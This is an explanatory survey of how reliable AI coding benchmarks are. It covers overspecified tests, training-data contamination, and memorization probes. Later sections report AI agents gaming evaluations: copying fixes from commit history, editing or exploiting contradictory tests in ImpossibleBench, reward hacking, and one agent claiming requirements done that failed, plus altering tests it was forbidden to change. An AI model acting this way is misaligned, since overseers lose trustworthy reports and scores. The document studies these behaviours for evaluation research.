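Estimates of how many tests are overspecified depend on what a competent developer should infer from the surrounding code. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task to deprecate the `length_is` template filter. Django has a warning class for features that will be removed in a particular version, and a developer who knows the project would probably use it. But the test also requires the exact wording of the warning, which the developer couldn't guess. Human annotators judged the tests inadequate for that reason.

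Epoch AI estimates that roughly 5 to 10% of the tasks in Verified are invalid, and says the share could be closer to 5% if reviewers rely more on an expert's knowledge of a repository's conventions. Aggarwal and Hu's judges also consider conventions, but they can't see the repository, so they may flag a detail that existing code would settle. They must also give a 3 or a 4 if they can describe one reasonable fix that fails, even if most developers would have made the choice that the tests expect.

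The four fair tasks that the judges flagged show the effect of this rule. For example, one test requires a list to be in a particular order, and another requires an exact error message. The specification leaves these choices open, yet nearly all the leading entries pass. A test can therefore be overspecified without causing many false failures. Its effect on a score depends on how often models write the alternative that it rejects.

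*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) uses a much narrower standard. Wang, Xu and He compared all 500 tasks in Verified with the pull requests and discussions behind them. They count an issue as lacking information only if a maintainer asked for more at the time, or if the discussion later changed what the fix should do. They reason that a model can hardly be expected to understand a report that confused an expert in the project.

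By this standard and several others, 68 tasks (13.6%) don't match the fix used to grade them. In twelve of them, as in the SymPy task, the pull request resolves several issues but the task describes only one. Some of the other mismatches, such as developers' fixes that later proved faulty, are unrelated to false failures.

Wang, Xu and He found only one task whose tests require an exact text or value that the issue doesn't give. That count looks too low, because django-16667 would be a second. The lack of questions from maintainers is also poor evidence that a report is complete. In this case, Slak filed the ticket and attached a patch, so nobody needed to ask what the widget should return.

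Breaking a convention can also matter less for a human contributor than for a model. A maintainer explains the objection, and the contributor revises the patch. A model on SWE-bench gets no such reply, so the tests are too strict about broken conventions for a reader who wants to know whether the model could resolve issues in practice.

### Loosen the test or complete the task

A benchmark's maintainers can loosen an overspecified test, add the missing detail to the task, or drop the task. Two repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro appeared in the autumn of 2026. Aggarwal and Hu describe the first, SWE-bench Pro Verified, which started from 119 tasks that users had publicly reported as faulty. Its creators revised 102 of them and checked the revisions by having models attempt the tasks. In 75 of the revised tasks, the tests had enforced text, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the task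 didn't specify. Since the creators began with reported problems, 75 is a minimum for the whole benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) follows a different rule and never changes a hidden test to match the instructions. If the tests enforce something that the instructions omit, Dan and colleagues add it to the instructions. If only a change to the tests would help, they generally drop the task. In one task, a program has to list the applications on a Mac, and the test expects an application stored as `Sample.app` to appear as "Sample". The instructions didn't say to remove `.app`, and every model configuration failed. After Dan and colleagues added that requirement, all five systems they ran solved the task.

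To validate each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the revised text. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. This directly tests for false failures, but one passing solution doesn't guarantee that every other reasonable solution would pass.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, or 19% of the original benchmark, the main fault was an unstated requirement. A larger group of 247 had faults in the grading set-up, such as a list of required tests that named a whole file, so that an unrelated failure in the file could make a correct patch fail.

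Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. The best models had reached about 80% on the original version by July 2026. The comparison is loose because the models are different and the most troublesome tasks are gone, but it suggests that many of the strongest models' remaining failures on the original version came from the benchmark rather than their code.

Adding details to a task can reveal the solution. Dan and colleagues had to repair 18 tasks and drop 4 in which the instructions revealed too much. One specified which block of code to change and in which function. To avoid this, the researchers describe what the program should do but not how the gold patch does it. They can't fully separate the two for a name like `get_annotation`, because it is part of the implementation and the tests won't run without it.

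Loosening a test creates the opposite risk, that it will accept incorrect code. In another pylint task, pylint-4661, the issue is a request that the program stop storing its data in its own folder in the user's home directory and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share/`. The developers' test requires a cache directory instead, and all 30 leading entries fail it. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains "pylint", as long as it isn't the old folder or directly in the home directory. All 30 patches pass this test, including one that uses the location named in the issue. But a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would also pass, and nothing in the issue supports that location.

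Their three conditions can't catch this. They ensure that the loosened tests still accept the gold patch and reject the unrepaired code, but the tests might accept a great deal of other wrong code. Running them on known wrong patches, or on mutants of the gold patch, would show how much the loosening had weakened them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends a similar check that strengthened tests catch more wrong patches without rejecting valid alternatives.

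The same task may need some tests loosened and others tightened. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of less widely used programming languages, gives a separate example of each repair. One set of tests required the program to store a piece of text in a particular way, and loosening it allowed three previously failing patches by Claude Opus to pass. Another set checked only some of the error types that the task mentioned, so an incorrect patch passed until the tests were repaired.

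### When the task supplies the name

Function benchmarks avoid part of this problem. The model receives the target function's name and arguments, so a test can't fail because the model called the function something else. The rest of the repository is already in place, including any helper functions that the tests import, so the pylint failure can't happen in its original form.

Tests can still require things the description doesn't state. A docstring describes one function, so its tests are less likely to include unrelated requirements than those for a pull request that fixes three issues. But docstrings also omit things, as the one for scikit-learn's `log_loss` does, and unstated values are as much of a problem as in issue fixes. If `clamp` were a target function and its docstring said only that swapped limits raise an error, `test_swapped_limits` would reject the same correct answer.

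Correct code is most likely to fail when the original function supplies the expected outputs, as in R2E. A developer who writes a test by hand usually checks behaviour they care about, but a generated input can test a case nobody thought about.

No one seems to have directly measured how often function benchmarks reject correct code. The closest evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks supply names for new functions and a list of requirements. GPT-5 scored three times as high with this information as without it, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the names from that of the requirements. Even with this information supplied, OpenAI's reviewers found that roughly a quarter of the tasks could still reject correct code. Supplying names therefore removes only one cause of false failures, so evaluators still need to examine the failed assertion before counting a rejected function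 as the model's mistake.

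## Passes that come from memory or from exploiting the tests

A correct answer is good evidence of how well a model will do on other code only if the model worked it out, rather than remembering it from training or finding a copy in its working environment. A model can also pass by writing code that targets the tests instead of the task, and such code is often wrong.

### Why functions from public repositories are exposed

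Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text in their training data, which includes a great deal of public code. In a function benchmark, the prompt is nearly the same text that came before the function's body in the original file. If that file was in the training data, perhaps many times in copies and later versions, the model may be able to continue the text from memory. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in the training data.

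Issue fixes match the training data less directly, since a user's report and the developers' change appear on separate pages. But later versions of the project normally contain the fix, and release notes may describe it.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python problems that call for short functions. They compared models' results on the problems that most and least resembled the models' training data, and found gaps of 32 to 62.5%. Memory may not explain all of this, because common programming problems are probably easier as well as more frequent in training data. RepoCod's functions come from 11 popular projects, so models have probably seen many of them, but these functions are longer and therefore harder to recall exactly.

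### OpenAI's memory probe

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its researchers considered almost impossible. It then built an automated probe, which it described in February 2026. GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task in the benchmark: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The probe worked like this:

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
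2. It questioned the other model over 15 turns and adapted its approach to the answers. It could also write the opening words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

OpenAI found strong cases for all three models and reviewed the published examples by hand. In the clearest one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task about usernames and reproduced details of the description and the gold patch, including the line numbers of the change.

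The other two examples are a little weaker. GPT-5.2 saw part of a task's description and wrote the two lines that the gold patch adds to Django's login code. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, where they would reject a valid login if a project identified users by email address and passed it as `email`. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the project before the fix. The question had also mentioned what the fix was meant to stop. The model clearly remembered the file, but it could have quoted those lines without having seen the fix.

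OpenAI gives examples but no rates. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested recall on the same benchmark by revealing each issue to a model piece by piece, without access to the repository. Human experts compared the model's answers with the hidden fix. Every model showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where the model named the right file or function, which it might have done from good general knowledge of Django.

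Remembering a task's patch raises a model's score only if the model wouldn't have solved the task anyway. If a model remembers the patches for 18% of the tasks, and could have solved 70% of those without remembering them, its score rises by at most 5.4 percentage points.

### How memory helps with unstated demands

The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task's description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would probably check new behaviour. The model could have learned about the parameter from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark. But the developers who first read the issue didn't have those notes, because that version of Django didn't exist yet.

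A model can pass a fair task by remembering the solution or by working it out. If a test is overspecified, working it out isn't enough, because the model also has to guess or already know a detail that the task description leaves out. OpenAI found evidence that models that have seen the problems are more likely to succeed for this reason.

This affects the best models most. Once they solve nearly all of the fair tasks, further gains must come from the unfair ones, where memory is the main advantage. The 31 tasks that made OpenAI suspicious are worth 6.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, far more than the usual gap between neighbouring entries near the top of the leaderboard. A more capable model could therefore rank below a weaker one that had more exposure to Django.

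### Newer, private and disguised tasks

Tasks created after a model's training can't be in its training data, but this protection lasts only until developers train the next model. OpenAI's probe found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. Ganhotra points out that two months later, OpenAI noted in its GPT-5.5 announcement that labs had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened SWE-bench Pro and two related benchmarks for signs of memorization before it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores.

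*BenchChecker* (2026) finds that removing the tasks it identifies as contaminated lowers the scores of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8% of their value, enough to take a score of 75% to about 66%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark for other programming languages, the drop is up to 55.9%. It averages about 40% for tasks of medium difficulty and 20% for easy ones, which *BenchChecker* attributes to greater reliance on memory for harder bugs. But contaminated tasks may also be easier for other reasons, in which case removing them would lower scores even for a model with no memory of them.

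Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by disguising the same tasks instead of removing them. They make four changes:

- They reword the issue.
- They rename the project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- They change the order of functions within files.
- They rewrite the code near the fault so that it looks different but behaves the same.

A program translates the agent's patch back before the usual tests run. For the reordered and rewritten code, Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed.

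The disguise lowered pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points, depending on the model, and renaming had the largest effect of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, pass@1 didn't change, although the agents needed more steps. This is good evidence that the disguise doesn't simply make every task harder. But the drop on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that the models had memorized particular fixes, because the disguise also hides the general layout of a familiar project, just as a renamed copy of Django would slow down a developer who has used it for years.

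Only rewording the task is a weaker remedy because the solution remains public. *SWE Atlas* uses new, expert-written task descriptions and compares successful solutions with the gold patches. The similarity scores for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were no higher than 0.16, far below what copying would produce. A model could still reproduce the idea behind a memorized fix in different code.

Private repositories protect better against passes that come from memory. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the tasks come from companies' licensed production code, and the best model solves 38.8%. With only ten tasks, though, the 95% confidence interval could extend about 30 points either way. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for bad tests, an objection Ganhotra raises to the internal benchmarks in labs' launch announcements.

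A compromise is to write new tasks for public projects. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve took this approach in DeepSWE, a benchmark with 113 tasks in 91 repositories. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so a model may know the code but can't have learned the fix from the project's later versions.

### Solutions left in the commit history

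Most projects track changes with Git, which stores a repository's history as a series of saved changes called commits. To create a task, benchmark builders often copy the whole repository and return its files to the version before the fix. Unless they also remove the later commits, the gold patch stays in the history, where an agent can find it and submit it, passing even overspecified tests.

SWE-bench Pro originally exposed the full repository history to the agent, as CAIS explains in its account of how it fixed this. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that a Datacurve audit found Claude models had passed tasks by reading the solution in that history. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was promoting a rival benchmark, but CAIS's account confirms that the agent could access the solutions.

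In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents, according to the version history in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied solutions from projects' commit histories. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. After the change, its overall score rose from 65 to 76, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73. Because the replacement also changed the tasks, these figures don't measure how much copying had raised any agent's score.

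Using private code doesn't prevent this kind of copying. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own codebase. Agents recovered solutions from the codebase's history and pull requests.

The usual remedy is to seal the environment. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access. CAIS hides the history and blocks GitHub's addresses, but warns that its fixes may be incomplete.

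Artificial Analysis now lets agents keep their internet access in part of its index. A program and a language model examine each agent's commands, and an attempt scores zero if the agent obtained the published solution. On the command-line benchmark, an agent isn't penalized for searching for the solution if it finds nothing and then solves the task itself.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counted models' searches for existing solutions. Nine models worked on 20 tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three runs per task. Nearly every model searched for a solution, although there was none to find because the environment had no network access and no later repository history. In a typical run, the model first tried to solve the task itself, then searched the repository's history when it got stuck, and sometimes went on to search the rest of the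 disk.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash made such searches in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 Code had only one flagged action and Claude Opus 4.8 had only one across all 20 tasks. Gui considers both of those actions ordinary engineering for the tasks involved. Some of the other flagged actions may be innocent too, because a programmer can have good reasons to look at installed libraries. The study didn't include OpenAI's models.

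Models searched for the answer most often on hard tasks. None did so on two of the simplest tasks: correcting a malformed email address and adding a missing file-type label.

### Tests that contradict the task

A model that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing what the task requires. It is hard to tell from the code alone whether the model exploited the tests or made an honest mistake. For instance, a model that writes the earlier version of `clamp` with the fixed limits 0 and 10 might have deliberately taken those numbers from the tests, or it might have misunderstood the task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore doesn't treat code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones as proof of exploitation.

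*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the ambiguity by using tasks that a model cannot pass honestly. Suppose someone changes one test to `assert clamp(5, 0, 10) == 6` and tells the model to follow the docstring if the two disagree. A correct `clamp` returns 5 and fails, so any code that passes must violate the docstring or interfere with the test.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. They made two versions of each task, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two assertions that contradict each other. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the gold patch or an empty patch could pass. The models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers told them not to edit the tests, and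 to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected a wrong value and 54% of those whose tests contained contradictory assertions. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a wrong value. Passing a wrong-value test leaves some room for doubt, because a model may sincerely believe that the test is right and the description is out of date. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, defended one such choice as backward compatibility. That explanation doesn't work for contradictory assertions, on which Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the SWE-bench tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

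Replacing loose instructions with the strictest ones lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks. Letting the model flag a SWE-bench task for a human and end the run worked better, reducing GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%.

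These rates show how often models exploit tests when a task can't be solved honestly, so they don't indicate what share of ordinary passes comes from exploitation. Models also exploit tests on ordinary tasks. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for exploitation in successful runs on the unaltered benchmarks, read some of the flagged runs themselves, and found that most of those did involve it. The same monitors caught 86 to 89% of the known cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench, so reading an agent's record of commands isn't a complete safeguard for repository tasks.

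*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses tasks that models can solve honestly and finds much less exploitation, with rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Such rates depend on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* counts confirmed cases only among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed everything would appear never to cheat.

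### Why training on test results may encourage it

Developers train many coding models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward often depends on whether the tests pass, so passing code earns the same reward whether the model worked out the solution, copied it or exploited the tests. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

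The incentive to search the repository's history is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose working out a solution succeeds in 10% of attempts, while searching the history for it succeeds in 90%. Training will then reward searching nine times as often. On a task that the model nearly always solves without searching, searching brings almost no extra reward.

This would explain why the searches in Gui's study were concentrated on hard tasks. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked the answers, which is plausible because builders often make those environments the same way as SWE-bench tasks. But Gui didn't train any models, so the study doesn't establish the cause. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that training on tests doesn't inevitably produce the habit.

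Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more exploitation on tasks whose original versions were easier. Gui, however, counts attempts to find an answer, while *ImpossibleBench* counts only exploits that pass the altered tests. In a large repository, a model may have to understand the code before it can pass them, even by cheating.

### What hidden tests prevent

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the models passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also passed fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer use the tests to check their work. Letting the models read the tests without changing them restored the pass rate on the original tasks. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly exploited the tests by editing them, but a model could still write code for the particular inputs it saw in the tests.

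SWE-bench hides its fail-to-pass tests from the model so that it can't tailor its code to them. But the tests are public and usually become part of the project along with the fix, so a model may remember them from training or find them in commit history left in the repository. Hidden tests also can't detect a remembered or copied solution, because the code is correct.

The grader must also protect the tests while they run, because the tests execute the model's code, which could interfere with the result if it can access the grading program. Artificial Analysis notes that Terminal-Bench 4.1 therefore runs an agent's code in a separate process with restricted permissions.

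In function benchmarks, a grader can show the model a few tests and keep the rest hidden, as in TENET's runs on RepoCod. Code written only to pass the visible tests would usually fail some of the hidden ones, if those use different inputs and check the results.

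## What passing tests leaves unmeasured

A project's maintainers may reject a patch that does everything its issue asks for if the code is hard to read, too slow or insecure. Tests that check a function's results seldom cover these problems, so a pass rate shows at best how often a model's code behaves correctly on the tested inputs.

### Qualities besides the right answer

| Quality | Code that can pass without it | Can a program check it? |
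|---|---|---|
| Readability | Twenty lines of nested `if` statements that do the work of `clamp` | Partly. A linter, a program that checks style, can flag long functions but not a misleading name |
| Fit with the project | A new function that repeats `clamp` instead of calling it | Partly. Tools find copied code more easily than the same idea written differently |
| Documentation | A new option that the docstring doesn't mention | Partly. A tool can see that a docstring exists, but not easily whether it helps |
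| Speed | A search for duplicates that compares every item with every other | Yes, by timing it on large inputs |
| Robustness | A `clamp` that turns a missing measurement into 0 | Yes, once someone decides what should happen |
| Security | A download function that opens any file on the server | Yes, for attacks that the tester thought of |

A duplicate search that compares every pair of items needs 45 comparisons for ten items and about 500 billion for a million, so a test with ten items won't reveal how slow it is on large inputs. Running times also depend on the machine, so a grader has to time the model's code and the reference solution on the same computer, several times each.

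The example of robustness comes from the reference solution, `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, which returns the lower limit when `x` is `nan`. Python programs often use `nan` to mark a missing number. A test could easily require an error instead, but the docstring doesn't specify which result is right.

### METR's review of 18 tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a trial that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers, although the same generation of models did well on benchmarks. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examines whether the way benchmarks score code explains part of the discrepancy.

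METR took 18 issues from the trial, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and 3 from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the developers' tests and passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the original solution on GitHub.

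METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen attempt for each of 15 tasks. They asked whether the project could merge the work, meaning add it to the main code, without substantial changes. None of the 15 attempts qualified, including the four that had passed every test. The counts below follow from METR's percentages:

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
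| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Passing the tests made little difference except in the first row. The formatting errors are surprising because the agent had instructions to run the project's style checks.

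In one task, similar to those in a function benchmark, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji made of several characters. METR considered its code functionally identical to the developers' version, which had 26 thorough tests. But the agent ignored a helper function already in the project, added redundant type checks and neglected the documentation. METR estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes. The average for all four passing attempts was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took, although METR calls these estimates very rough.

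Zero mergeable patches out of four is weak evidence about passing patches in general. If half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. On LessWrong, METR cautioned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects are also large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software. The agent was also basic.

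### Maintainers judge patches that pass SWE-bench

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger study, with real maintainers as reviewers. The four reviewers, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, assessed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The patches covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR used the other 31 for a side check.

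The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub without knowing who had written it. They worked as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks and were told to overlook missing tests. They also reviewed 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR uses that 68% as a baseline. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 divided by 68, or 50%. The adjusted scores average 24.2 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the passing patches.

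The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Stronger tests might catch the first two problems. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core function. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

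The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. METR found some evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result depends on which models the comparison includes.

### Is the gap just picky reviewers?

Taste certainly plays a part in maintainers' verdicts, and perhaps the main part. Maintainers rejected a third of the gold patches, which their own projects had merged. On average, they rated the gold patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable change, so many of the rejections concerned final details.

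METR therefore repeated the analysis with a more lenient threshold, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the gold patches reach that level. The models' success rates were still only about half of their test pass rates, a gap that is hard to explain by maintainers being fussy about details.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 gold patches, the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about ±13 points. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. A baseline of 55% would shrink the average gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. Some maintainers may also have recognised the gold patches from their own projects and judged them more leniently.

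A bigger difference between the two groups is that most of the human patches went through review and revision before the projects merged them, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR says the results don't show a limit on what agents can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the quality problems. The study measures only how often a maintainer could accept a passing patch as it stands. Someone willing to send patches back with comments could expect to accept more of them, though reviewing also takes time.

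METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. In a separate check of 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. The assumption holds better for these older models than for current ones. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened overspecified tests, up to a third of the leading entries' failures became passes.

### Whether the ranking survives

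A pass rate that is too high for every model could still put the models in the right order. METR doesn't dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but its appendix contains figures that bear on this. They are time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by the tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
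| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranks first in both columns. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' verdicts, which fits its weakness in code quality. The shorter times are extrapolations from a benchmark with few very short tasks, so a difference between 2 and 4 minutes means little. Judging by these figures, a large gap in pass rates between models from one developer is probably real, but a small gap between models from different developers may not reflect which one a maintainer would prefer.

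There is also reason to expect the order to become less reliable, because developers can train a model directly on test results much more easily than on whether a maintainer likes the code. A developer that relies heavily on training against tests may raise its model's pass rate more than the quality of its patches.

### Grading function and security separately

A benchmark can test qualities such as security by running code. For example, a function might return a user's uploaded file by opening `"uploads/" + name`. This works for `photo.jpg`, but a request for `../settings.py` makes the function read outside the uploads folder and return the program's settings. An ordinary test checks that the function returns the photo, while a security test checks that it rejects the request for the settings.

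In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark that tests whether agents' code is secure as well as whether it works. Vibe coding means describing a feature to an agent and accepting the code with little or no review. They searched projects' histories for features that a developer had first written with a security hole and later fixed. The agent has to implement the feature in the repository from a description that doesn't mention security. One set of tests then checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether an attack succeeds. The benchmark has 186 Python tasks covering 77 kinds of security weakness.

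*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* reports that 57% of the solutions from Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent scaffold worked, but only 11.8% were secure. The gap was wider for a newer model in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), where GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the tasks (173) and the security tests on 28.49% (53). At least 120 of its 173 working solutions therefore failed the security tests.

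In every SusVibes task, a human developer got the security wrong the first time, so the original developers would score close to zero. The agents' rates therefore don't show that people do better, or how often agents write insecure code in general.

A security test can be reasonable even if the description doesn't ask for protection, since few users would regard a function that exposes the server's settings as a legitimate reading of their request. Even when Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave the agent hints about the relevant kind of weakness, security rose by only about 3 points, and the share of working solutions fell by as much as 7 points.

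Feedback seems to work better than hints. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes FALCON, a system that attacks the functions an agent has changed and returns any successful attack for repair, for up to five rounds. FALCON raised the security rate for every model tested and largely preserved the code's functionality. Training can also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that training a model to plan and test for security improved security and raised its share of working solutions on SusVibes by 13.6 points.

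The security rate means little by itself. A download function that refuses every request is safe, and *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. The benchmark's main score is therefore the share of tasks on which the same attempt passes both the functional and the security tests. Even this shows only that the code withstood particular attacks. BaxBench, for example, runs expert-written exploits against a complete web application (*MACGen*, 2026), and code that withstands them may still be vulnerable to an exploit the experts didn't write.

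### Finishing a whole assignment

SWE-bench gives the model a written issue, but programmers in a company often have to find out first what they are supposed to build. The benchmark *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a short handoff note in a simulated company, where another language model plays its 26 colleagues. Each colleague knows only some of the requirements, and the company's records partly contradict one another.

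The assignments in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) are far larger than SWE-bench's issues. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines in 60 files, and the agent has eight hours.

An assignment counts as completed only if all its tests pass, so the agent must meet every requirement and break nothing that already worked (Antipov, 2026, *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны*). GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7, although each passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests. No other model completed more than one.

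Such a strict standard makes low scores likely. If an agent had a 79% chance of meeting each of an assignment's ten independent requirements, it would complete only 9% of such assignments. A single overspecified test could also cause a correct solution to fail.

Failing to ask the right questions only partly explains the agents' failures. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, a weaker model, all the requirements at the start, the share of fail-to-pass tests they passed rose by about 16 points, but they completed no more assignments than before. Cornelißen reports that in Claude Opus 5.5's runs, the agent had learned of the relevant requirement for 56% of the failed tests that belonged to a known requirement.

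Of the 826 requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done, 255 failed their tests. Work that is 63% finished could still be valuable if a colleague knew what was missing, but with these errors in the reports, the colleague would have to check everything. In 15 of 94 assignments that forbade changes to existing tests, the agent altered or deleted test code, which a reviewer would want to know even if the hidden tests passed.

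### Rubrics and model reviewers

Human review is the most direct way to judge the qualities that tests miss, but it is slow. METR left 3 of its 18 tasks unreviewed in 2025 for lack of time, and in 2026 had maintainers review only half of the gold patches. Reviewers also have to start over for each new model, whereas tests can be rerun with little effort.

A rubric, a list of written criteria for a good solution, makes the judgment more uniform. A criterion might be "calls the existing `clamp` instead of repeating its logic". *SWE Atlas* combines automatic checks with a rubric for qualities such as maintainability. It includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent has to reorganise code without changing what it does. Ordinary tests alone can't grade these tasks, because the untouched code would pass them all.

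Rubric scores depend on how the criteria are combined. *sudo L7* (2026) gives agents 60 tasks to handle as senior engineers would, and an attempt fails if it misses one critical criterion. Claude Fable 5.2 passed about 52% of its attempts. With three attempts per task, the margin of error for a score near 50% is between 7.3 and 12.7 percentage points. Rubric scores are therefore subject to sampling error, as pass rates are, and also to errors of judgment by whoever applies the rubric.

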